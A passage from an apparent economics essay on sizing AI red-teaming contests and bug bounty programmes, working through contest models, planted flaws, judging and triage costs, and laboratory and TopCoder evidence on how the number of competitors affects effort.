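In the example, 3.19 searchers spend about $79,700 in total, or 79.7 per cent of $100,000. The rest of the cost distribution does not affect this limit.

Suppose finding the flaw is worth $1 million to the organiser after paying the prize. Going from 10 invitees to 100 adds about $2,800 of expected value per extra invitee. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises the chance of success by 0.051, which is worth about $51,000, or only $57 per extra invitee. The next thousand invitees add about $3 each.

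Gersbach and colleagues assume that invitations cost nothing, so an organiser in their model loses nothing by sending the last thousand invitations. If vetting and admitting each invitee costs $200, the per-person cost in the earlier base example, the organiser should stop at about 170 invitees, which gives a 0.76 chance of success.

A larger prize would help more than a larger crowd. For an unlimited crowd, Gersbach and colleagues derive the best prize as

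*V = W·c₀·ln(Wq/c₀)/(Wq − c₀)*

where *W* is what the find is worth before the organiser pays the prize, or $1.1 million here. The best prize is about $162,000. It raises the highest achievable chance of success from 0.797 to 0.955, and the organiser's expected gain after paying the prize from about $797,000 to $895,000. How the organiser divides the money also matters. For a given total, a single prize produces the highest chance of success, and equal prizes for every rank produce the lowest.

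The chance of success cannot exceed 0.797 because even the most able person in the example needs $25,000 to make a search worthwhile. If costs start at zero, the chance is 0.777 with 10 invitees and 0.994 with 100, and it approaches certainty as more people are invited. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy the search or want the reputation may have costs close to zero. An organiser who can attract enthusiasts therefore has more reason to invite many people than one who relies on professionals giving up paid work.

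All these figures assume that searchers succeed or fail independently. If three people try the same well-known jailbreak techniques, their combined chance of success is lower than that of three independent searchers. On the other hand, if the flaw requires an unusual background to find, a larger crowd can include someone who has it. The model leaves this out because it gives every searcher the same *q*.

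### Racing attackers

In *Crowdsearch*, an organiser loses nothing if the flaw stays hidden. A developer whose system is already in use can lose, because an attacker may find the flaw first. Gal-Or and colleagues model this race, in which a vendor invites *n* expert researchers, who compete with *m* attackers to find one severe flaw. Each researcher and attacker chooses how intensely to search, at a cost that rises with the square of that intensity. A researcher who finds the flaw first earns the bounty and some reputation. If an attacker finds it first, the attacker makes an illicit gain and the vendor suffers a breach.

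Each researcher's effort in equilibrium is

*K(p + R)/((n + m)c)*

where *K* is the probability that the flaw exists, *p* is the bounty, *R* is the value of the reputation and *c* measures how costly it is to search. An additional researcher therefore makes the other researchers search less. But the attackers' effort follows the same pattern, so they search less too.

For a private programme, Gal-Or and colleagues give the best number of invited researchers as

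*n = (√(9m² − 10m + 1) − (m − 1))/4*

The formula gives about 4.8 researchers for 10 attackers and about 50 for 100, approaching half the number of attackers as that number grows. Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a vendor should always invite fewer researchers than there are attackers, because incentive dilution makes researchers in a larger group search less hard.

The derivation of the invite-size formula has a problem. It puts the best bounty into the vendor's profit and then varies *n* as if that bounty did not depend on it, although by the paper's own formula the best bounty falls as the vendor invites more researchers. The derivation also holds the number of attackers and the release date constant, which is reasonable when comparing invitation lists for one product.

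A numerical example shows that this matters. Ten attackers search for a flaw that certainly exists. A breach costs the vendor 40 and earns the attacker 28, the search-cost parameter is 2 for both sides, and reputation is worth nothing. The vendor's expected loss from breaches and bounties is as follows:

| Invited researchers | Best bounty | Expected loss with the best bounty | Expected loss with a bounty of 13 |
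|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 30.9 |

The loss keeps falling as the number of researchers rises well past 4.8, whether or not the vendor adjusts the bounty. So the formula doesn't give the best number in this example, even under the model's own assumptions.

But these figures don't prove that eight is better than five in practice. To keep the algebra simple, Gal-Or and colleagues give everyone an equal basic chance of finding the flaw first and then adjust it for effort, so even a researcher who does nothing has some chance of finding it first. With eight researchers and the best bounty, each researcher searches about an eighth as hard as an attacker, yet one of the researchers finds the flaw first 27 per cent of the time. If chances were proportional to effort, as in a lottery contest, the same effort would give the researchers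 a combined chance of only 9 per cent.

The formula also leaves out operating costs. Gal-Or and colleagues discuss these separately, and say that a vendor has more reason to restrict entry if overheads grow with participation or with poor reports. In the example above, those costs would be the only reason to restrict entry. To use the formula, an organiser would also need to know how many attackers there are, and few organisers know this.

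*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a different race, in which the same hacker may report a flaw or exploit it, depending on which pays better. The company also searches for the flaw. Each party's chance of finding it first follows the lottery rule, with an added term for the possibility that nobody finds it. Here too, more participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company, which in some cases should reduce the reward as the number of cooperative hackers grows. The bounty improves security overall, but it may lead the remaining attackers to try harder.

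### When only the best result counts

A large crowd is easier to justify when the organiser wants the single best finding. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) argue that a company setting a problem can benefit from a larger group even if each person works less, because it gets a more diverse set of solutions. Earlier economists had argued that this loss of effort was a reason not to have many people work on the problem.

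The lottery contest can be rewritten to show how this works. Suppose that an entrant who spends *x* produces a finding with a quality score of *r* ln *x* plus luck, and that the highest score wins. Let luck follow the Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1, which has a long upper tail and a standard deviation of about 1.3. Each entrant's chance of winning is then proportional to *x* raised to the power *r*, exactly as in a lottery contest with that exponent. If *n* equal entrants supply total effort *X*, the expected score of the best finding is, apart from a constant,

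*r* ln *X* + (1 − *r*) ln *n*

The first term contains total effort, which levels off as more people enter. The second term is the benefit of dividing the same effort among more separate tries, and it keeps growing. This benefit is larger when *r* is small, meaning quality depends more on luck and less on effort.

With a $100,000 prize and *r* at one half, 22 entrants would spend about $2,170 each, and 464 entrants about $108 each. Total effort rises only from $47,700 to $49,900, but the expected best score rises by 1.55, more than a standard deviation of luck. If *r* is 1, the second term disappears, and going from 22 entrants to 464 adds just 0.04 to the expected best score.

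The best number of entrants also rises faster with the value at stake when the organiser wants quality than when it wants total effort. Suppose that each entrant costs $200 and *r* is one half. An organiser who wants quality should admit 51 people if each point of quality is worth $20,000, and 101 if it is worth $40,000. For an organiser who wants total effort, doubling the value of that effort raises the best number by only about 41 per cent, because the number grows with the square root of the value.

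As in *Crowdsearch*, this argument depends on the tries being independent. A thousand entrants who all adapt the same published jailbreak, or use the same AI tool to write their attacks, give the organiser far fewer than a thousand separate chances of an exceptional result. The organiser also has to pick out the best finding. If the judges miss it, or can read only some of the submissions, the organiser loses part of the benefit of a large crowd.

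### Planting a flaw

An organiser can make searching more attractive to the people it has already invited instead of inviting more. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting a flaw in the system and offering a separate reward for finding it. An earlier version of the Crowdsearch model, *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (2023), included this option, along with paid experts and multiple prizes.

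An organiser can attract searchers by planting a flaw and offering a reward for finding it. A bounty for real flaws alone may be worth little to a searcher. If there is a 1/2 chance that a flaw exists and a 1/2 chance that a given searcher would find it, a $1,000 bounty is worth at most $250 to that person, even without rivals. The organiser knows that the planted flaw exists and can make it easy enough for every searcher to find, so a $1,000 reward for it is worth the full $1,000 to someone without rivals. People who come for that reward may also find real flaws while searching.

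Gersbach and colleagues show that one planted flaw is enough. A planted flaw is valuable to the organiser only as an incentive, and the easiest one to find provides the most incentive per dollar promised, so the organiser gains nothing by adding harder ones.

In one example, the organiser invites two people, each with a search cost equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A flaw exists with probability 1/2, and if it does, each person who searches has a 1/2 chance of finding it. Finding it is worth 2 to the organiser, who can promise rewards of at most 1/2. If one unit is $100,000, the find is worth $200,000 and the limit on rewards is $50,000.

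If the organiser offers the entire $50,000 for finding the real flaw, each invitee searches with a probability of about 12 per cent, and the organiser's expected gain is about $8,800. If it instead offers about $34,000 for the real flaw and $16,000 for an easy planted one, each invitee searches with a probability of 22 per cent, and the chance of finding a real flaw, if there is one, rises from 12 to 21 per cent. The expected gain rises to about $11,100, even though the organiser expects to pay $9,900 in rewards instead of $2,900.

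Planting lets the organiser pay out the prize money more often without promising more of it, so it helps only when the budget is too small to attract as much searching as the organiser wants. In the example, an organiser who could promise more than about $94,000 would do just as well with an ordinary bounty. Planting is more likely to help when real flaws probably exist or when finding them is very valuable.

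Planting a flaw does not remove the limit on large crowds. In the earlier example with a $100,000 prize and costs starting at $25,000, suppose the organiser spent the entire prize on a planted flaw that every searcher would find. The expected number of searchers would rise from 3.19 to 3.92, and the highest achievable chance of finding the real flaw from 0.797 to 0.859. Raising the ordinary prize to $162,000 would achieve more.

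Gersbach and colleagues assume that a single search can reveal both the planted flaw and the real one. In practice, someone who finds the planted flaw early might collect the reward and leave. An organiser could reduce this risk by planting the flaw where people can reach it only by examining the parts of the system the organiser wants tested.

Participants also need to trust that the planted flaw exists, especially if nobody finds it. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the organiser could send out an encrypted copy of the altered code before the search and release the keys afterwards. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that it can open later but cannot change. A zero-knowledge proof would show at the start that the flaw exists, without revealing where it is. These methods are for ordinary software, and a weakness trained into a language model would probably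 be harder to specify and prove this way.

A planted flaw can also help an organiser run the programme. Reviewers could give priority to reports from people who have found it, since those people have shown they can search competently. The number of people who find it indicates how many are searching, which an organiser often can't observe directly. If half of all searchers would find the planted flaw and 20 people report it, about 40 people are probably searching.

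## When running and judging costs depend on entrants' effort

The base example leaves out the organiser's computing and judging costs. Including them can lower the best number of entrants slightly or a great deal, depending on what makes the costs grow and whether the strain on the judges also affects entrants.

Four examples with invented figures show the difference. Each starts from the base example, in which the organiser has $100,000 available, each dollar of effort is worth $1 to the organiser, and each entrant adds $200 in costs. The best number of entrants in the base example is 22.

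### Costs in proportion to effort

Suppose entrants value their time at $50 an hour, and in an hour an entrant makes eight attempts and two submissions. If each attempt costs the organiser 50 cents in computing and each submission costs $8 to judge, that hour costs the organiser $20. The effort-linked cost *a* is then 20/50, or 0.4.

The organiser now gains only *b − a* from each dollar of effort, so the net benefit becomes

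*(b − a)X(n) − V − F − kn*

and the best number is close to

*√((b − a)V/k)*

When *a* is 0.4, *(b − a)V/k* is 300, and its square root is 17.3. The best number of entrants is 17, because the 17th adds $221 after judging costs, which is more than the $200 headcount cost, but the 18th adds only $196.

If *a*, the cost of processing a dollar of effort, is at least as large as *b*, the value of that effort, no contest makes a profit, even if a sponsor donates the prize. When *a* is smaller than *b*, effort-linked costs affect the organiser's profit more than they affect the best number of entrants. For example, if a dollar of effort is worth $3, an *a* of 0.4 lowers the best number from 39 to 36 and the organiser's profit by about $39,000.

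In this illustration, total effort stays below the prize, so the judging bill stays below *aV*, or $40,000. The bill is $38,182 with 22 entrants and $39,914 with 464.

That ceiling exists only if an hour costs entrants the same however long they have already worked. Many people can easily spare a few hours, but further work costs them sleep or paid employment. Suppose that working *h* hours costs an entrant *ch²*/2 dollars. An entrant then stops where one more hour raises his or her expected winnings by exactly *ch*, and the total hours worked by *n* equal entrants come to

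*√(V(n − 1)/c)*

This total has no upper limit. If *c* is 5, 22 entrants work about 648 hours in total, and 464 entrants work about 3,043. The entrants' combined cost rises only from $47,700 to $49,900, because each person in the larger group works only the hours that cost them least. But the organiser pays $20 in computing and judging for every hour worked, so its bill rises from about $13,000 to about $61,000.

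Judging costs also reduce the best number of entrants much more here. If an hour of work is worth $50 to the organiser, the best number is about 313 without judging costs and about 113 with them. This number varies with the square of the organiser's gain per hour, so judging costs that cut the gain from $50 to $30 remove nearly two-thirds of the entrants. In the simpler version, the same percentage cut removed less than a quarter. The version with rising costs probably fits contests for hobbyists better than contests for full-time professionals.

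### Cheap reports from every entrant

In the next illustration, every entrant sends in 15 reports that took almost no effort, such as a language model's guesses about where a flaw might be. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour spends 12 minutes on each, so each report costs $20 to judge. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, estimates validation costs the same way, multiplying the time spent on each candidate flaw by the validator's hourly cost. It counts validation as part of producing a finding, because findings from a tool that generates candidates cheaply can still be expensive if few of the candidates are real.

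The 15 reports add $300 to the $200 that each entrant costs, so *k* rises to $500. The 14th entrant adds $549 of effort, which is more than *k*, but the 15th adds $476, which is less, so the best number of entrants falls to 14.

This cost still depends on headcount, because each entrant sends the same 15 cheap reports no matter how much other work they do. The original formula therefore still holds with the higher *k*. Unlike the cost of judging real effort in the lottery contest, the cost of judging cheap reports grows without limit as entrants join. With 464 entrants, reviewers would have to read 6,960 reports at a cost of $139,200, which is more than the prize.

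Twelve minutes may be too little time to judge a report. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why reviewers reject bounty reports, describes AI-written reports that look convincing at first but contain fabricated evidence or shallow reasoning. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), an analysis of data from Google's bounty programme, describes an influx of such reports in 2025 that sometimes raised reviewers' workload to a critical level. *From Reviewers' Lens* expects that, as language models improve, reviewers will have to rely less on how a report reads and more on reproducing the attack. If reproducing the attack took an hour per report, *k* would be $1,700 and the best number of entrants would be 8.

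People have a reason to send poor reports if each one costs them almost nothing. Suppose a report costs 50 cents to generate and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $1,000. The sender gains 50 cents on average, while the organiser spends $20 reading the report. A fee slightly above 50 cents would make such reports unprofitable but would hardly matter to someone with a tested finding.

A fee also changes how people compete. *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (Whitmeyer, 2021) studies contests in which entrants choose how much risk to take and pay to submit the result. Charging a fee is always better for an organiser who wants the best top entry. For an organiser who wants the highest total performance, the best fee is either the lowest or the highest possible. Savings on judging would be another reason to charge.

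### One budget for the prize and the judging

So far the prize has stayed at $100,000 whatever the other costs. Suppose instead that the organiser has a grant of $100,000 to cover the prize, headcount and judging, and wants as much total effort as possible. If *B* is the budget, the prize is what remains:

*V = B − kn − aX*

In a lottery contest *X* equals *V(n − 1)/n*. Combining the two equations gives

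*X = (B − kn)(n − 1)/(n + a(n − 1))*

When *a* is zero, total effort is greatest with 22 entrants, who compete for $95,600 and supply $91,255 of effort. This is also the best number in the base example, where the organiser weighed a dollar of headcount cost against a dollar of effort. The trade-off is the same here because each dollar spent on headcount comes out of the prize and reduces effort by nearly a dollar.

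With *a* at 0.4, the best number of entrants is 19. Per-entrant costs come to $3,800 and judging costs to about $26,400, which leaves a prize of about $69,800 and produces $66,100 of effort. Judging costs reduce total effort by more than a quarter but lower the best number of entrants by only three.

A large crowd uses up far more of a fixed budget. Admitting 464 people would cost $92,800, leaving a prize of about $5,100 and roughly the same amount of effort. Admitting 500 would leave no money for a prize.

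*Contests with Size Effects* (Eggert and Kolmar, 2005) analyses a more general contest in which the total prize depends on the number of participants. It finds that each person's expected gain can fall at first and then rise as more people join. The rise requires a prize that grows with the number of participants, which might happen if sponsors paid more for a larger contest. Under a fixed grant, each new participant shrinks the prize and adds to the number of people sharing it, so each person's expected gain only falls.

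The organiser also has to announce the prize before it knows how much there will be to judge. If submissions exceed the forecast, it must find more money or judge more slowly and less carefully.

### When judging becomes slower or less accurate

Entrants work because work improves their chance of being paid, and overloaded judges weaken that connection. Suppose that the judges assess submissions properly with probability *r* and otherwise, in effect, pick a winner at random. An entrant who spends *x* while the others spend *Y* then wins with probability

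*r·x/(x + Y) + (1 − r)/n*

Only the first part depends on effort. An entrant therefore stops working where *rVY/(x + Y)²* equals 1, and total effort is

*X = rV(n − 1)/n*

Late awards lead to the same formula if the delay makes a prize of *V* worth only *rV* to the entrants. The expression also matches the one for Cornes and Hartley's contests with diminishing returns. The difference is that *r* now depends on how many people enter. As an illustration, let

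*r(n) = 1/(1 + n/200)*

If 200 entrants each send 15 low-effort reports, the judges receive 3,000, and at that load effort counts half as much as it would with perfect judging.

| Entrants | *r* | Total effort with perfect judging | Total effort with overloaded judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | $50,000 | $49,505 |
| 10 | 0.95 | $90,000 | $85,714 |
| 15 | 0.93 | $93,333 | $86,822 |
| 22 | 0.90 | $95,455 | $85,995 |
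| 44 | 0.82 | $97,727 | $80,104 |
| 100 | 0.67 | $99,000 | $66,000 |
| 464 | 0.30 | $99,784 | $30,056 |

Total effort is now *200V(n − 1)/(n(n + 200))*. It is greatest when *n² − 2n* equals 200, at about *n* = 15.2, so 15 entrants supply the most effort. A 16th would reduce the total. This is true even without a headcount cost. With 464 entrants, total effort would be only 30 per cent of the prize. With the usual $200 headcount cost, the best number of entrants is 12.

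Effort depends on the judging itself only in this illustration. When costs are proportional to effort or come from reports that take little effort, judging costs the organiser money but gives entrants no reason to change what they do. When one budget covers everything, judging reduces the prize, but entrants still spend the same fraction, *(n − 1)/n*, of the announced prize. Overloaded judging lowers that fraction. The organiser can't work out effort first and subtract the costs afterwards, because predicting effort requires knowing the state of the queue.

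Adding entrants reduces total effort, though, only if they create work for judges out of proportion to their own effort, as low-effort reports do. Suppose instead that only real effort creates work for judges, and that *r* is 1/(1 + *X*/100,000). If each entrant ignores his or her own effect on the queue, total effort is about $59,800 with 22 entrants and $61,700 with 464. Judging problems hold effort down at both sizes, but the larger group still does slightly more, because any fall in total effort would shorten the queue and give entrants more reason to work.

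Slow judging and random judging have the same effect on a given group of entrants, but opposite effects on how many people choose to enter. In the base example, with a $50 cost of entering, 44 people chose to enter. If *r* represents delay, the number falls to 40, because the prize is worth less to everyone. If it represents random awards, the number rises to about 1,800, because people can do little work and still have a reasonable chance of winning. Together, they supply only about $10,000 of effort. An open contest that becomes known for arbitrary judging could therefore attract entrants who make the judging worse.

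The formula for *r(n)* is invented, and the fall to 0.30 is probably too steep to result from delay alone. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on real bug bounties, notes that organisations and researchers may exchange messages for weeks or months before settling a report. But at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, waiting three months lowers the value of a prize by only about 2.4 per cent. For *r* to drop sharply, mistakes would have to be frequent or entrants would have to doubt that they will be paid.

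Gal-Or and colleagues include such mistakes in an endnote to their model of researchers racing attackers. If the vendor wrongly downgrades a severe flaw with some fixed probability, the researcher's expected reward shrinks in proportion, just as it does with a constant *r*. They set this probability to zero in the main analysis and don't let it rise with the number of reports. In their discussion, however, they describe feedback from judging to effort, warning that inviting more researchers without being able to fix flaws faster risks "clogging queues and eroding researcher incentives".

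More judges would reduce the problem. If the judging team had ten times the capacity, so that *r* was 1/(1 + *n*/2,000), effort would peak at 46 entrants instead of 15, and the peak would be about $8,800 higher. With 464 entrants, the extra capacity would add about $50,900 of effort, so more judges are worth far more to an open contest than to one that already limits entry.

### Payouts and leaks in bounties

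In a bounty, the payout also rises with effort. If entrants found one new flaw for every $2,000 of effort and the organiser paid $1,000 for each, the payout would add 0.5 to *a*. But entrants find new flaws more slowly as they start to report the same ones.

Suppose that a system has 100 flaws and each valid report is equally likely to concern any of them. After *s* reports, the expected number of different flaws found is

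*100(1 − 0.99ˢ)*

The first 100 reports reveal about 63 flaws, and the next 100 reveal only 23 more. At $1,000 per flaw, bounties total about $63,400 for the first hundred reports and $23,200 for the second. Triage at $100 a report costs $10,000 for each hundred, so the triage cost per new flaw rises from $158 to $431. Paying only for new findings saves the organiser from paying several bounties for one flaw, but somebody still has to identify the duplicates.

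In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, researchers who search harder find the flaw before attackers more often, so the vendor expects to pay more in bounties but lose less from breaches. An organiser who limits entry only to control the bounty bill could therefore lose more from attacks than it saves in bounties.

Each person who finds a flaw could leak it. If a finder has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a flaw before the developer fixes it, and a leak costs $50,000, every valid report adds an expected $500 to the organiser's costs. Duplicates also add to the risk, since a researcher who is paid nothing for finding a known flaw still knows how to exploit it. The expected cost of leaks grows with the amount of successful searching, and paying only the first finder doesn't reduce it.

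Gal-Or and colleagues assume that researchers in a bounty programme follow its disclosure rules, so in their model the risk of uncoordinated disclosure disappears when the vendor adopts one. Zhang, Demirezen and Kumar (2024), in *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective*, instead count possible leaks among the programme's costs. They find that having more researchers, or more capable ones, doesn't necessarily lower an organisation's total costs.

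### When headcount costs are a fair approximation

Treating costs as separable works well when *a* is small compared with *b* and judging stays prompt and accurate. If processing costs 10 cents for each dollar's worth of effort, the best number of entrants in the base example falls only from 22 to 21. Automatic judging often meets both conditions, since an extra submission costs little and doesn't have to wait for a person. But it stays prompt and accurate only if entrants can't easily fool the judge and don't flood the staff with appeals.

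Limits on attempts can also make costs more predictable. If each entrant may make at most 500 attempts and each attempt costs 2 cents, nobody uses more than $10 of computing. The organiser can then add $10 to *k* and ignore the difference between active and inactive entrants.

However, a limit that stops people who would otherwise continue also lowers total effort. Suppose no one can supply more than $1,000 of effort. In the base example, 22 entrants would then supply only $22,000 instead of $95,455. Each newcomer would add about $1,000 until there were 99 entrants, when people would no longer want to exceed the limit. With a headcount cost of $200, the best number of entrants would rise from 22 to 99. An organiser who limits attempts in order to save on computing may therefore need more entrants.

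When the organiser can restrict entry, small errors in estimating these costs do little harm. Using the $200 headcount cost throughout and keeping to 22 entrants in each of the four illustrations would lose the organiser at most about $2,500 compared with the best number. The loss is about $1,400 in the illustration with low-effort reports and the full $2,500 in the one with overloaded judging. Losses become serious in an open contest with hundreds of entrants, where reading low-effort reports can cost more than the prize and poor judging can discourage most of the effort. Public bounties that rely on human triage are particularly exposed to these losses.

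### What published models include

Most theorists mention judging costs as a reason to limit entry but leave them out of their models. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) cites the US National Science Foundation, which has few reviewers and uses short letters of intent to discourage weak proposals before formal review. But the trade-off in the paper's model is about incentives, because admitting fewer people changes what those admitted believe about their rivals.

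Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, also start from a shortage of reviewing capacity. They say AI tools make online contests so easy to enter that evaluating every entry becomes slow and expensive. In their model, the organiser ranks registrants by ability, admits the best and publishes the ability score of the strongest person it excluded. If the cost of performance is proportional to the level of performance, the organiser should offer one prize, and total performance is then the same for any shortlist of two or more people.

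That happens because total performance depends on the expected ability of the second-best registrant, who is on every shortlist. The model leaves out the cost of admitting each person, so all shortlists are equally good in it. If it included that cost, a shortlist of two would be best. In 2025, Liu and colleagues had recommended a shortlist that grows with the number of registrants when the organiser wants total effort. The newer result is easier to reconcile with the limit that a fixed prize places on effort.

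*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* assumes that submitting a report and fixing the flaw cost nothing, to focus on competition between the company and hackers. In an extension on duplicate reports, it finds that a policy that is better at reducing duplicates can leave the company worse off. One possible reason is that penalising duplicates also discourages searching by people who would have found something new.

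Gal-Or and colleagues also leave operating costs out of their profit equation. They note that a fixed overhead, such as legal work or a permanent triage team, may make a bounty programme not worth running, but doesn't change the best bounty for a vendor that runs one. They also remark that overheads that rise with participation strengthen the case for restricting entry. This is plausible, because a higher *k* lowers the best number of researchers wherever each additional one brings a smaller benefit. But an organiser can't use the remark to calculate how many fewer people to invite.

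*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds a triage cost to that model, proportional to researchers' total search effort, as in the first illustration. Researchers join until their expected gain just covers the cost of taking part, which includes the work of meeting a platform's rules, such as proving that an attack succeeds. Attackers avoid this cost because they don't use the platform.

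In their main numerical example, ten attackers compete with the researchers, and the vendor keeps its bounty fixed. A rise in the cost of taking part reduces the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. Each of those who remain searches 17 per cent harder, but their total search effort falls by 60 per cent. In the simple lottery contest, the same drop in numbers would reduce total effort by less than 8 per cent. The difference arises partly because search costs in this model rise with the square of each person's effort, so a few people can't cheaply replace many. The vendor's expected cost from breaches, bounties and triage is as follows:

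| Triage cost per unit of search effort | Vendor's cost with 26 researchers | Vendor's cost with 9 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 17.2 |

The smaller group becomes cheaper once triage costs more than about 0.21 per unit of search effort. Below that level, the smaller group loses more from additional breaches than it saves on triage and bounties. If a breach costs the vendor 10 instead of 30, the threshold falls to about 0.12. A vendor that loses more from a breach should therefore accept a higher triage cost per unit of effort before reducing the number of researchers.

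The result depends on the vendor keeping its bounty fixed. In the main example, a vendor that can choose a new bounty never gains from the higher participation cost, because it could reduce the number of researchers by offering less money. A lower bounty would save money on both bounties and triage, whereas a higher participation cost makes a group of any size more expensive to attract.

Oyama and colleagues chose their figures to match earlier numerical examples rather than estimating them from bounty records. The threshold also depends heavily on how often attackers find a flaw first. When they lowered the attackers' gain so that attackers were first in between 5 and 50 per cent of cases, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. A vendor would need to know what a flaw is worth to attackers to tell which side of the threshold it was on, and its own records don't contain that information.

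Oyama and colleagues' triage cost also leaves out reports that researchers put no work into. They mention a 2016 model by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags that includes the cost of validating invalid reports, but it has no race between researchers and attackers. Oyama and colleagues conclude that a model with a separate flow of spam would be needed to determine whether rules against poor reports help vendors. In their own model, a longer queue costs the vendor money but doesn't affect how soon or how reliably researchers are paid.

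## Experiments and software contests that varied the number of competitors

The calculations so far assume that entrants can work out how much effort is worthwhile. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories, where they set the number of competitors, and in online programming contests, where the number varied largely by chance. In both settings, people responded to extra rivals differently than the simple formula predicts.

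### Laboratory contests with two, four and nine people

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) reports on lottery contests run at a laboratory in Pittsburgh. In each round, every participant received 1,200 tokens, decided how many to spend on a chance of winning 1,000 more, and kept the rest. Group size stayed the same throughout each ten-round session, but the experimenters reshuffled the groups before every round. At the end, they picked one round at random and paid participants $1 for every 100 tokens from that round.

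| Group size | Predicted spending each | Actual spending each | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 500 | 662 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 889 | 2,934 |

In the experiment, people with eight rivals spent about as much as people with one, although the lottery formula predicts that they will spend less than half as much. Total spending therefore grew almost in proportion to group size, and groups of nine spent nearly three times the value of the prize.

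Each group size had only three sessions, and average spending in the nine-person sessions ranged from 251 to 380 tokens, so the experiment could have missed a moderate fall in spending. But even the lowest of those averages is more than twice the prediction.

In larger groups, more people spent little or nothing, while others spent far more than the average. The two roughly cancelled out, so an organiser who saw only the total would not notice that many entrants had nearly given up.

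The average member of a nine-person group spent 326 tokens for an expected prize of 111. Given how much the others were spending, the most profitable choice was to spend nothing. Lim and colleagues estimate that average spending in these groups fell only a little with practice, from 345 tokens in the first round to 307 in the tenth and last.

### Why people overspend

In most laboratory contests, participants spend more than theory predicts. Researchers have suggested that this happens because people misjudge their chances, enjoy winning for its own sake or make mistakes. Lim and colleagues find that their data fit well with a model in which people often make mistakes but are still more likely to choose profitable amounts than unprofitable ones.

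Someone who picked an amount at random would spend 600 tokens on average, however many rivals they had. Mistakes therefore pull average spending towards 600 in every group, and they have the largest effect in large groups, where the profitable amount is lowest. Participants in large groups also learned less from experience. When people with one rival changed their spending after a round, they moved in the more profitable direction 65 per cent of the time. People with eight rivals did so 49 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

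The amounts people spent in the laboratory can't be applied directly to a red-teaming contest. If the prize were $100,000, 22 entrants who each spent a third of it would each be putting in more than $30,000 of work for a 1-in-22 chance of winning. The participants in Pittsburgh were spending tokens the experimenters had just given them, and Lim and colleagues cite three studies in which people spent less when they received fewer tokens than the prize was worth. Red-teamers spend their own time, and those who keep losing can stop entering.

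Earlier experiments did find some incentive dilution. Lim and colleagues describe one by Anderson and Stafford (2003), who asked each participant to choose how much to spend in each of six contests. People generally spent less when they faced more opponents, though they spent more in five-person contests than in contests of two or four. Asking the same person about several group sizes may draw attention to the differences between them. People who enter an AI contest see only one group size, as the participants in Pittsburgh did.

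These experiments show how people react to rivals when the organiser controls everything else. But spending tokens is much simpler than searching for flaws. Each token gives the same chance of winning, while an hour of searching may turn up nothing, or a flaw that someone else has already reported. An organiser therefore can't use total spending in the laboratory to predict how many flaws a larger group would find.

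### Whether too many people enter

In an open contest, people also have to decide whether to take part. *Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2012) let participants choose between entering a contest and taking a fixed payment for staying out. In theory, people should keep entering until both choices pay the same on average.

As predicted, a larger prize attracted more entrants and more spending. But entrants earned less than they would have by staying out when the prize was small, and more when it was large. Free entry may therefore draw too many competitors to a contest with a small prize, yet leave room for more in one with a large prize.

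*Contests with entry fees* found excess entry more consistently, in an experiment with groups of two and three. In five of the conditions, theory predicted that some people would enter and others would stay out, and in four of those five, more people entered than predicted. Entrants also spent more than predicted at every fee level, and higher fees reduced their spending only very slightly. This is mildly encouraging for an organiser who wants to use a fee to discourage careless reports, because it suggests that people who pay to enter will still work.

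Overconfidence may be one reason too many people enter contests. In a theoretical model, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) find that more people enter a lottery contest when they overestimate how much their effort will improve their chances. Slight overconfidence makes people in a large group work harder, but strong overconfidence makes people in a small group work less, presumably because they think they are already winning.

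### Telling entrants how many rivals they have

Jiao, Ke and Liu (2022), in *When to disclose the number of contestants*, work out whether publishing the number of entrants or keeping it secret produces more total effort when entry is costly and people decide whether to enter. In their model, disclosure changes neither how often people enter nor how much of the prize's value they use up in effort costs, but it can change how much effort they make for the same total cost.

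Hiding the number of rivals produces more work if each further hour costs an entrant more than the last. Entrants who know the number might work 20 hours in a small contest and 10 in a large one, or 15 on average. If working *h* hours costs 2.5*h*² dollars, their average cost is $625. Entrants who don't know the number work the same hours in every contest, and $625 pays for 15.8 hours. If each further hour instead costs less than the last, perhaps because most of the difficulty lies in learning the system, disclosing the number produces more work.

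*Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry* describes a laboratory experiment that varied whether the number of entrants was disclosed and how much people were paid to stay out. When that payment was low, disclosure had no effect on total spending, as theory predicted. Keeping the number secret would be hard in an AI contest anyway, because a public leaderboard shows most of the active entrants.

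### TopCoder's programming contests

TopCoder, an online platform for software contests, provides the best field evidence on the number of competitors. In its regular algorithm contests, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests scored their programs for correctness and speed. Several hundred people usually took part, and TopCoder divided them into "rooms" of at most 20. Everyone worked on the same problems but competed for prizes and rank mainly within their own room.

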